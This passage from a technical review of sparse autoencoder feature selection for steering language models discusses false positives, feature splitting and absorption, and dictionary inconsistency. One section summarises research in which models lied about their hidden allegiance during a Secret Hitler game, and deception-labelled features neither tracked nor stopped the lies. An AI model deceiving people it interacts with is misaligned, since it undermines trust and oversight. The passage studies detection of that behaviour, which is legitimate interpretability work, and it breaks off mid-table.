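Arad and colleagues' filter accepts or rejects the feature that came with a concept, without searching for another one. Using these features for all the concepts at layer 20 would still give an average of 0.293. If each rejected concept scored zero, the filter would have to keep at least 54% of the concepts at layer 20, and 82% at layer 31, to match the unfiltered average. In their main experiments, which covered all layers, a threshold ten times lower already removed about 60% of the features.

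This warning is still useful, because you could then use a prompt instead for the rejected concepts. The output score might also help you choose between several candidate features for one concept, and testing that would measure its value in a search more directly.

Dropping concepts also distorts comparisons with other methods. The remaining concepts may be easy for every method, as the higher prompting scores on Stack Exchange tags suggest. A fair comparison would test ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting on the same reduced list.

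Liu and colleagues handled this better when they tested their labelling agent, DAFI, on AXBENCH. They plotted the average steering score against coverage, the share of pairs that the filter keeps. At full coverage, every filter gets the same score because none has dropped any pairs. If a filter is useful, the average score rises as coverage falls.

DAFI's gains of 23.2% over no filter and 30.5% over the output score imply that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter (1.232/1.305 = 0.94). This does not flatly contradict Arad and colleagues, who used a larger model and emphasised their strictest threshold. A filter that helps only when it removes nearly everything adds little to the area under the whole curve. Still, the output score's benefit on AXBENCH is not yet reliable across models and thresholds.

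### Tests that fix the concept first

To learn how often a search succeeds, you would choose a list of concepts without looking at the dictionary, search for a feature for each one, steer with that feature and count every failure. Two works from September 2026 meet some of these conditions.

For each concept, *MAxBench* (2026) uses a dataset to score every feature in a public SAE by how well it separates the concept's positive and negative examples, then keeps the top 16. The reported score is an average over all concepts, so a concept with no good feature lowers it. However, the benchmark measures how well a method recovers concepts from the model's activations, not how well the method controls what the model writes.

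*Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures the response to steering. It ranks features by how much more often they are active on prompts for a task than on neutral prompts and keeps the top 300. It then discards features that barely change the model's next-token probabilities and tests the rest at strengths up to 20.

Even after both filters, many features were hard to steer. In a 9-billion-parameter model, the tested strengths were insufficient to determine the response for only 2.7% of features in layer 20, but for 46% in layer 36. This is a reason for caution about the advice to look for steering features in late layers. The difference may arise because activation vectors tend to grow with depth, which makes the same strength a relatively smaller push. A feature can also pass the filter for effects on the output without promoting the intended concept, because that filter counts any change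 in the probabilities.

AXBENCH's own AUROC selection, which scored 0.157, is still the closest to a full test because it searched for a feature for every concept and counted every failure. Its concepts came from the labels of existing features, which should favour the dictionary, but its weak contrast set should make good features harder to find. Cho and colleagues' CorrSteer and OpenAI's search for persona features also fixed their targets in advance and changed behaviour, but together they covered too few behaviours to estimate how often a search for a new concept would work.

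## Why a selected feature may track something else

A feature can rank first on a contrast set, carry a fitting label and still represent something other than the concept. If a search for apologies returns such a false positive, there are several things the feature might really track:

| Cause | What the "apology" feature might really track |
|---|---|
| A word or style that accompanies the concept | The word "sorry", or formal letters |
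| A broader concept | Any expression of sympathy or regret |
| A narrower concept | Apologies from airlines |
| Several meanings in one feature | Apologies and weather reports |
| A pattern peculiar to one dataset | Emails, if every positive example is an email |
| Text about the concept | Articles on how to apologise |

### Cues that accompany the concept

Examples of a concept often share a word, format or style, and a feature for any of these will separate the examples from other text. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examines features that separate good from bad reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, where "good" solutions are those with a high reward score. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. A classifier that used only words and phrases reached an AUROC of 0.83, and three structural cues (length,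 a boxed answer and a closed reasoning block) recovered most of the separation. A "good reasoning" feature from this comparison may therefore detect only that a solution is finished.

A feature's activation can also depend on the length of the activation vector. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) used 85 short prompts to look for features for contradiction and paradox in Gemma 3 4B. Several candidates were active on nearly every prompt, and some correlated with the vector's length at up to 0.91. Such a feature could score higher on contradictions just because those prompts produce longer vectors.

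Another of Lee's candidates was active on three of the 32 paradox prompts and on none of the other 53. A feature active on three random prompts would have about a 5% chance of activating only on paradoxes, so among a few dozen such features, one or two would look equally specific by chance. Lee used the same prompts to choose the features and to display them, and presents them only as candidates.

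### Features that are too narrow or have several meanings

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is broader than its name, since it was also weakly active on other bridges. Features can also be too narrow. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for colour near gendered language and another for colour in a particular grammatical role, instead of a single feature for colour.

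Zhang and Wang found a pair like this in a dictionary for Pythia-160M. One feature was active on "the" 316 times, and the other was active on possessives such as "whose" 57 times. Both were active together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each direction at places where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the same target word by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average). A feature can therefore be too narrow as a detector but have much the same effect as its neighbours when you amplify it. This was one pair on 18 prompts, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

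A feature can also have unrelated meanings. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical feature that is active on both Socrates and Los Angeles. If both are rare, a small random sample may contain neither, and a label that mentions only Socrates will look correct.

In their own test, they give a language model the feature's label and three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activation. The model has to order the texts by activation, and guessing would be right one time in six. They ran this test on more than 600 SAEs and compared the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation with the rest. The model ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the others.

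The difference is small overall, but it was about 5 points for dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features active, as *Qwen-Scope* does. Dictionaries with a learned threshold, the type used in Gemma Scope 2, showed no significant difference, though Zhang and Wang suggest this may be because the ones they tested had many active features. Ranking by mean difference favours features with large activations, so it is probably slightly more likely to select features with mixed meanings.

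### Patterns peculiar to one dataset

Researchers knew about this problem before they used SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to detect historical events or sentences that start with a date. On novels, the sentences that activated it most were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

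Annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also found a pattern for 82% of randomly chosen directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with something in common, even if the direction has no general meaning. The study tested neurons and random directions in one model's final layer, so its percentages don't carry over to SAE features.

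Some evidence suggests that rankings of SAE features also depend on the dataset. Ma and colleagues ranked features in six layers of Gemma 3 models on two sets of reasoning text, one about mathematics and one about general questions. The two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features. Two random lists of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the selected "reasoning" features depended on which dataset was used.

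### The test of reasoning features

Ma and colleagues then tested what these features detect. Their main experiments covered seven layers in three models, each with both datasets, for a total of 14 configurations. For each configuration they did the following:

1. Take 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 ordinary passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, each at most 64 tokens long. Keep the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*, the mean difference divided by the spread.
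2. Find the tokens and short phrases on which each feature is most active, and insert a few of them into 500 ordinary passages, for example by putting three tokens at the start.
3. Compare the feature's activation with that on 500 unchanged passages. Count the feature as responding to tokens if any of eight ways of inserting them gives Cohen's *d* of at least 0.2.
4. Take up to 20 of the features that did not respond. Have Gemini 3 Pro propose what each one detects, then write counterexamples.
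5. Have Gemini decide from all the evidence whether the feature represents reasoning.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to tokens alone, or 23% to 66% if you count only large effects (*d* of at least 0.8). Chance explains very few of even the small effects, because with 500 passages in each group, an unrelated feature would reach a *d* of 0.2 in at least one of the eight ways less than 1% of the time.

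In the configuration where the fewest candidates responded, their average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after inserting tokens and 558 on reasoning text. Inserting tokens therefore closed 94% of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text in the average but only 36% in the median, so a few features with large activations probably account for much of the result. Token effects were also much weaker in Gemma 2, where 43% to 56% of candidates responded but only 1% to 8% showed a large effect.

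For the remaining features, Gemini wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that raised the feature above half of its highest activation on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage on which the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. One feature was as active on "First, I need to wipe the table" as on the same opening in a solution to an arithmetic problem about marbles. It no longer activated when the solution began "Start by noting the 7 marbles" instead.

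None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments passed, and neither did any of 126 more in the additional experiments.

### Whether any feature could have passed

When every candidate fails a test, you need a positive control to show that something can pass it. Ma and colleagues don't describe one. They could have put a well-understood feature, such as one for French text, through the same steps with a suitably changed definition. If that feature had also failed, the test would be too strict to show much about reasoning.

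The test is strict. Gemini could write five candidate false positives in each of up to ten rounds, and the search stopped once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind. If a feature is wrongly active on only 10% of texts designed to fool it, 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of producing at least three false positives, so a feature that is good enough for many practical uses could easily fail.

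Gemini also proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and made the final decision. The activations are objective measurements, but whether a text contains reasoning is a judgement, and some of the published examples are debatable. In one text that is supposed to contain no reasoning, someone checks the recommended tyre pressure and works out which tyre looks low. One supposed paraphrase of a reasoning passage is a single sentence saying that background information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries, and a true reasoning feature should be inactive on it. Other examples, such as the one about wiping the table, are convincing.

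The ordinary passages from the Pile also contained few hard negatives, which are texts that share the concept's words or style but not the concept itself. Ranking features against such passages tends to favour those that respond to phrases like "First, I need to". The study is therefore strong evidence that a contrast set with few hard negatives selects features for surface cues, but weaker evidence that the dictionaries contain no reasoning features. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by activation, and accept that many features together might represent reasoning.

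### Why sparsity can favour a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect cue features. They write the activation vector on reasoning text as the sum of a cue that is the same every time, such as the word "wait", and content that varies:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v**₁ is the cue's direction, and **g** is random content spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, all perpendicular to each other. The average squared length of **g** is 1. The dictionary is perfect, with one feature for each of the *k* directions. The activations *z*ᵢ minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

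$$\Big\|\mathbf{h}-\sum_i z_i\mathbf{v}_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

The penalty reduces the size of every activation by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is in one piece, so it keeps *a* − λ/2. The content is in *k* − 1 pieces with a typical size of *b*/√(*k* − 1). As *k* grows, the pieces get smaller and most of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem limits how much of the content's squared length survives on average:

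$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 2} z_i^2\Big]\le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The bound falls exponentially as *k* increases. With *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, the exact shares are:

| Directions the content is spread over | Typical size of each piece | Cue kept | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
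| 25 | 0.2 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 64% | 1% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries that keep only the *K* largest activations. If the content is spread over 4,000 directions and *K* is 50, the dictionary keeps at most about 25% of it.

The same argument would apply to apologies. The word "sorry" is stable, but people can admit fault in many ways.

However, the theorem assumes that the varied content has no direction in common. If all reasoning shared a direction, that direction would survive just as well as the cue, because the theorem separates stable parts from varied ones, whether they represent words or meaning. The theorem also assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas a real SAE can learn features for common combinations. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which seems right.

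### When a cue feature is still useful for control

A feature that tracks only a cue might still control the behaviour you care about. Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test with the three top-ranked features from one layer of Gemma 3 12B, adding each at twice its highest activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Steering | AIME | GPQA |
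|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes the results as minimal changes or degradations, and its abstract mentions only minimal changes. But a fall in GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The test used a single strength and no random directions for comparison. It shows that two of the features can badly harm performance, but not whether any of them would help at a lower strength.

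In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied questions that Qwen3-1.7B can't answer, where the model either refuses or makes something up. Amplifying one *Qwen-Scope* feature for the opening words of a refusal changed the most likely next token to a refusal opening in all 30 cases.

Only about a third of the openings that steering produced became real refusals, so the control was weaker than it looked. In the rest, the model went back to answering the question. Kazei got the same rate by forcing the opening words without steering. Inserting the cue directly is therefore a useful baseline for a cue feature, because if steering the feature does no better, you could just insert the words.

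Pushing in the opposite direction worked better. It turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers intact. This may be because the model's refusals tend to start with a few standard phrases. Suppressing "sorry" would probably be less effective at preventing apologies, since a model can write "we take full responsibility" instead.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that even successful control does not necessarily establish what the original model computes.

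### False alarms when the concept is rare

Even a small false-alarm rate can cause trouble if the concept is rare. If a share π of texts contains the concept, and a feature is active on a share *r* of those texts and a share *f* of the others, then the share of its activations that are correct is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Feature A in the earlier invented example had 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, so its precision is about 1.8% if one text in 1,000 contains an apology.

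If you suppress this feature wherever it is active, you change about 55 texts without an apology for every text with one. How much that matters depends on what the feature does in those texts. To get a precision of around 50%, you would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%:

| False-alarm rate | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, you would need about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms at all.

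Requiring two features to be active at once can improve precision. If each has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and they make independent errors, precision rises to about 24% and recall falls to 81%. But two features that both detect the word "sorry" will make the same errors, so combining them would help very little.

### Features labelled as deception

Searching labels for "deception" can return features that respond to text about lying but are inactive when the model itself lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. They gave each model a transcript in which it secretly led one side and the other players asked about its loyalty. All 38 models lied at least once.

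They then searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active.

DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed and amplified more than 100 features related to deception, identity and similar concepts in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model generally kept lying. Doing the same with a banana feature could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool did work for a simple topic.

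An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lie but made the text much less coherent. Amplifying a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Amplifying "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. So at least one feature with a deception label did affect lying, though only by increasing it.

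DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran 2 to 30 trials per model, too few for firm statistics on most models. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies may be closer to role-play than to spontaneous deception. The researchers also suggest that deception features could be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them breaks the text.

Most importantly, DeLeeuw and colleagues chose the features by their labels. A better test of the dictionary would rank features by how well they separate lies from honest answers in the same game, then steer with the best ones. In a second experiment, about insider trading, they did rank features by examples, but they compared prompts where the model made the illegal trade with prompts where it refused, rather than lies with honest answers. The top features included "quantity fields in structured data",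 "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that these features capture ethical decision-making, but the features look more like ones for the vocabulary and format of trading.

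## Why a search misses features that matter

A search can miss features that carry part of the concept even when every feature it returns is good. Missed features matter most when the goal is to suppress the concept, and SAEs often divide concepts in ways that make such misses likely.

### Splitting

The "San Francisco" feature that became eleven features in a larger dictionary is an example of splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an earlier example in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

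The general feature may disappear. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain that a large dictionary can have features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. The decoder direction of each of these three features then includes some of the punctuation direction.

When a concept is split across several features, each one also ranks lower in a contrastive ranking. Suppose a dictionary has ten features for ten kinds of apology, each active on a tenth of the positive examples and on no negatives. Each has an AUROC of at most 0.55, so the invented "polite language" feature from the earlier example, which has an AUROC of 0.76, would rank above all ten.

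Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detect splitting with sparse probes in *A is for Absorption*. They fit a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on, and count a split whenever one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. Their test concept was the first letter of a word. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a second feature raised F1 for the letter L by about 0.08, and later ones added less than 0.01 each. One feature was active on words starting with "l" and the other on words starting with "L". This kind of split does little harm, because selecting both features recovers the concept.

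### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to match the concept but doesn't activate on certain examples. On those examples, a more specific feature activates instead and also represents the general concept.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". A different feature was active only on forms of "short". Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe had learned, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation vector.

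The model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating this feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating it had no significant effect.

Absorption happens because it makes the activations sparser. Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **c** the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length 1. The word "short" gives the vector **p** + **c**, and other S words give **p**. Chanin and colleagues consider two features whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

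$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{p} - \delta\mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}$$

On "short", the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ. Training therefore favours δ = 1, where the S feature doesn't activate on "short". The proof allows **d**₂ to have a length greater than 1, which many SAEs don't. If you rescale **d**₂ to length 1, the total at δ = 1 is 1.41 instead of 1. That is still less than the total of 2 at δ = 0, so training still favours δ = 1.

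The proof assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. This is true of many concepts people want to control. For example, an apology from an airline is always an apology. When Chanin and colleagues relaxed the assumption slightly in a small simulation, the general feature still activated when both concepts were present, but its activation was 0.67, compared with 1 when only the general concept was present.

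A contrastive search would almost certainly miss the "short" feature. A sample of 100 words starting with S might include "short" once or not at all, so the feature's average activation would hardly differ between the two sets. A label search would miss it too, because the feature's label would be about the word "short".

Missed features of this kind could explain why interventions work on some examples and not others. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by zeroing the feature for the true letter and activating the feature for another. With the best dictionaries, this worked well on average, but it completely changed the answer for some words and did nothing for others. They did not test whether absorption was the cause.

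### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if all the main features for its letter are silent, the probe still identifies the letter, and one other feature clearly dominates the ablation effects and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

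They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* gives an average rate of 3.2% for dictionaries of about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The rate was 12.7% in a dictionary with 22 active features per token and 1.0% in one with 445.

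These rates are probably too low, because the definition excludes words where the main feature is only weakened or where several features share the absorbed direction. A denser dictionary isn't an easy fix, because Chanin and colleagues found that its features tended to be active on the wrong words, whereas those in sparse dictionaries tended to miss words they should detect.

Most of the evidence comes from spelling. Dvořák also tested for absorption with capitalisation, using two measures that gave different results. The first was whether a single feature outside the main ones supplies most of the concept's direction, which was true for 12% of words, compared with 3% for random directions. The second was ablation, which Chanin and colleagues also used, and it showed no absorption in 727 words on Gemma 2 2B or 273 words on Gemma 2 9B. Dvořák suggests that the dictionary spreads capitalisation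 over several features, so the model doesn't depend on any one substitute. That would still be a problem for a search, which would have to find a group of features rather than one absorbing feature.

Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small language model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, one feature was active on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature. Training a dictionary differently can reduce this kind of absorption.

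Their Matryoshka SAEs prevent this by making the first features in the dictionary work without the rest. If **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* features, training minimises the sum of the errors for several values of *m*:

$$\sum_{m} \left\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \right\rVert^2$$

In a Matryoshka dictionary, a female-words feature near the start must respond to "Lily", because the smaller reconstructions can't use the Lily feature. On Gemma 2 2B, this design reduced absorption and improved results on tests of removing concepts, but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. If a suitable model has both standard and Matryoshka dictionaries, a Matryoshka one seems better for a broad concept.

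### Concepts that are absent or combined with others

The dictionary may have no feature for the concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports this even for letters of the alphabet. In the paper's sparser ReLU dictionaries, the features that best matched a letter were active on only 9% to 70% of that letter's words, and no other feature had absorbed the remaining words.

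Rare concepts are more likely to lack a feature. As Jørgensen and Hansen note, training probably favours frequent topics, because a feature for a frequent topic reduces the reconstruction error more often. If two features reduce the error by the same amount whenever they are active, one that is active on one token in 1,000 reduces the total error 100 times as much as one that is active on one token in 100,000. Jørgensen and Hansen's minimum of 50 posts per tag may therefore have removed many topics that had no feature. For the same reason, a dictionary trained only on web pages could easily lack a feature for something that happens mostly in chats.

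A dictionary can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one is active at a time. The larger dictionary then has no feature for "blue".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction of an "Albert Einstein" feature from parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions,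 so the parts are far from a complete description. But if they are roughly right, a search for "German" that returns only a feature for the German language or Germany would miss the German component of the Einstein feature.

You may also be searching at the wrong layer or position. In the spelling task, Chanin and colleagues found that information about the first letter moved away from the word's position at around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. If you search at that position in a later layer, you could find a feature that no longer affects the answer.

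### Why a bigger dictionary doesn't solve the problem

Searching the largest dictionary is not always enough, because larger dictionaries do more than add missing concepts. Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had similar information, which is now counted twice.

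Under a quick rule used for GPT-2, a feature in the larger dictionary counted as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 were new compared with a dictionary half the size. One of them was active on "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

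So the smaller dictionary was incomplete. But many of the other features in larger dictionaries were narrower versions or combinations of features in smaller ones, which is how broad concepts get lost. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives a complete list of basic features and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two small models, with dictionaries of up to 98,304 features, but nothing in their results suggests that the problem disappears with size.

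Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

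Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Whether you found a feature for those citations could depend on which dictionary you searched.

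Fewer than 70% of concepts may disappear when you change the starting weights, because the second dictionary might represent the same concept with several features, none of them close to the original. Unshared features also tended to have lower label scores, so the disagreement is probably smaller for features that people would choose. Agreement was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for those that keep a fixed number of features active, and earlier work found over 90% agreement between small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2.

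In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that developers should report how well a dictionary's features agree between training runs. That would help someone judge whether one search is enough.

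### Adding the neighbours of top-ranked features

If splitting spreads a concept over similar directions, you could look for missed features near the ones you have found. Liu and colleagues, who compared ranking scores, do this with neighbour integrated feature selection (NIFS).

They first tested whether the usual approach of taking the *k* highest-ranked features works well. They steered with between 100 and 1,500 features on three tasks:

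- **Knowledge conflicts:** answering from the prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorised.
- **Sentiment:** continuing film reviews positively.
- **Detoxification:** avoiding toxic text after prompts that tend to produce it.

As the researchers added more features, success generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these mixtures beat the top 100. This shows that the ranking wasn't perfect, but it is a weak test, because with that many attempts some mixtures could win partly through measurement noise.

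Liu and colleagues then compared each feature's direction with that of a linear probe trained on the same examples. Similarity fell quickly down the ranking, but several low-ranked features were still closely aligned with the probe. They take this as a sign that the ranking misses useful features, but a feature that resembles the probe may not steer well. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with the probe's direction itself raised success on knowledge conflicts only from 41.1% to 42.4%, while the SAE methods reached 58% to 60%.

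NIFS works as follows:

1. Rank the features with any existing score and keep the top 2*k* as a pool.
2. Take the highest-ranked feature as a "core" feature.
3. Add the β features in the pool whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to it.
4. Move to the next feature in the ranking and repeat until there are *k* features in total.
5. Multiply each neighbour's steering strength by its highest similarity to any core feature.

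In an invented example, *k* = 4 and β = 1. The top-ranked feature is for "sorry", and its nearest neighbour in the pool of eight is ranked seventh, with a similarity of 0.5. The second-ranked feature is for regret, and its nearest neighbour is ranked fifth, with a similarity of 0.3. NIFS selects the features ranked 1, 7, 2 and 5 and drops those ranked 3 and 4. If the seventh-ranked feature's normal steering strength is 6, NIFS uses 3.

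Liu and colleagues added NIFS to the mean difference, SAIF, STA and SpARE. These are the average gains in success rate over the four, in percentage points, with the smallest and largest gains in brackets:

| Model | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.2 (0.1 to 1.8) | 1.9 (1.3 to 3.0) | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.2) | 1.0 (0.6 to 2.0) | 1.3 (0.0 to 4.2) |
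| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.6) | 1.5 (−0.2 to 2.8) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.9) |

Adding neighbours raised success in 35 of the 36 comparisons, but more than half of the changes were below 1.2 points. One of the larger gains was for sentiment on Llama 2 7B, where success with the mean difference rose from 59.7% to 62.7%. The choice of ranking score mattered much more, since on the same task and model, STA reached 45.1% and SpARE 65.6% without any neighbours.

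The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3% for detoxification with the mean difference on Llama 2 7B, is the least reliable. Liu and colleagues say that unusually high scores for this combination came from the model producing meaningless text, which counts as non-toxic. They limited the main test to 100 features to reduce the problem. They also tuned an extra setting in NIFS, β, for each task, which may account for some of the smallest gains.

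Neighbours did help more than other additions. In a separate comparison on detoxification, filling the set with random features from the pool did worse than using neighbours for all four ranking methods, and so did selecting ten times as many features. (The baseline scores there differ from those in the main results, so the sizes of the differences are hard to interpret.)

But features with similar directions can have different meanings. One of the top five features for detoxification on Gemma 2 2B, for strong frustration or anger, had a neighbour for profanity (similarity 0.20). Another, for medical test results, had a neighbour for punctuation marks (similarity 0.44). It therefore makes sense to read a neighbour's examples before adding it.

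For a narrow concept, even features that do match it may add little. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) found that steering several Eiffel Tower features together barely improved on steering one well-chosen feature. One feature can be enough to make a model mention a landmark, whereas positive sentiment can take many forms. Neither experiment tests suppression of a single concept.

### Estimating what the search missed

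You can't count missed features directly, but you can estimate how much of a concept the selected features account for. Suppose a search for apologies has selected two features, A for apologies in general and C for formal apologies. The figures in this example are invented.

**Compare probes.** Train one probe on the activations of A and C, one on all the features in the dictionary and one on the raw activation vectors. Then test all three on new texts, half of them apologies:

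| Probe trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and C | 86% |
| All features | 92% |
| Raw activation vectors | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%, so A and C provide 36 of the 46 points that the raw vectors add above guessing, or 78%. The probe regains 6 of the 10 missing points when it can use the rest of the dictionary, so a better search might recover them. The other 4 seem to be in the reconstruction error, or in features that the probe couldn't combine well, and a different dictionary may help more.

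**Divide up the difference-in-means vector.** Every activation vector is the sum of a fixed bias, the features' contributions and the error, so the difference-in-means vector for apologies, **v**, divides exactly into

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \Delta\mathbf{e}$$

where Δᵢ is the difference in feature *i*'s average activation between apologies and other texts, and Δ**e** is the difference in the average error. You have to compute all the averages over the same tokens. The share of **v** that a selected set *S* accounts for is

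$$\text{share}(S) = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose **v** has length 4, so the denominator is 16:

| Part | Δ | **d** · **v** | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
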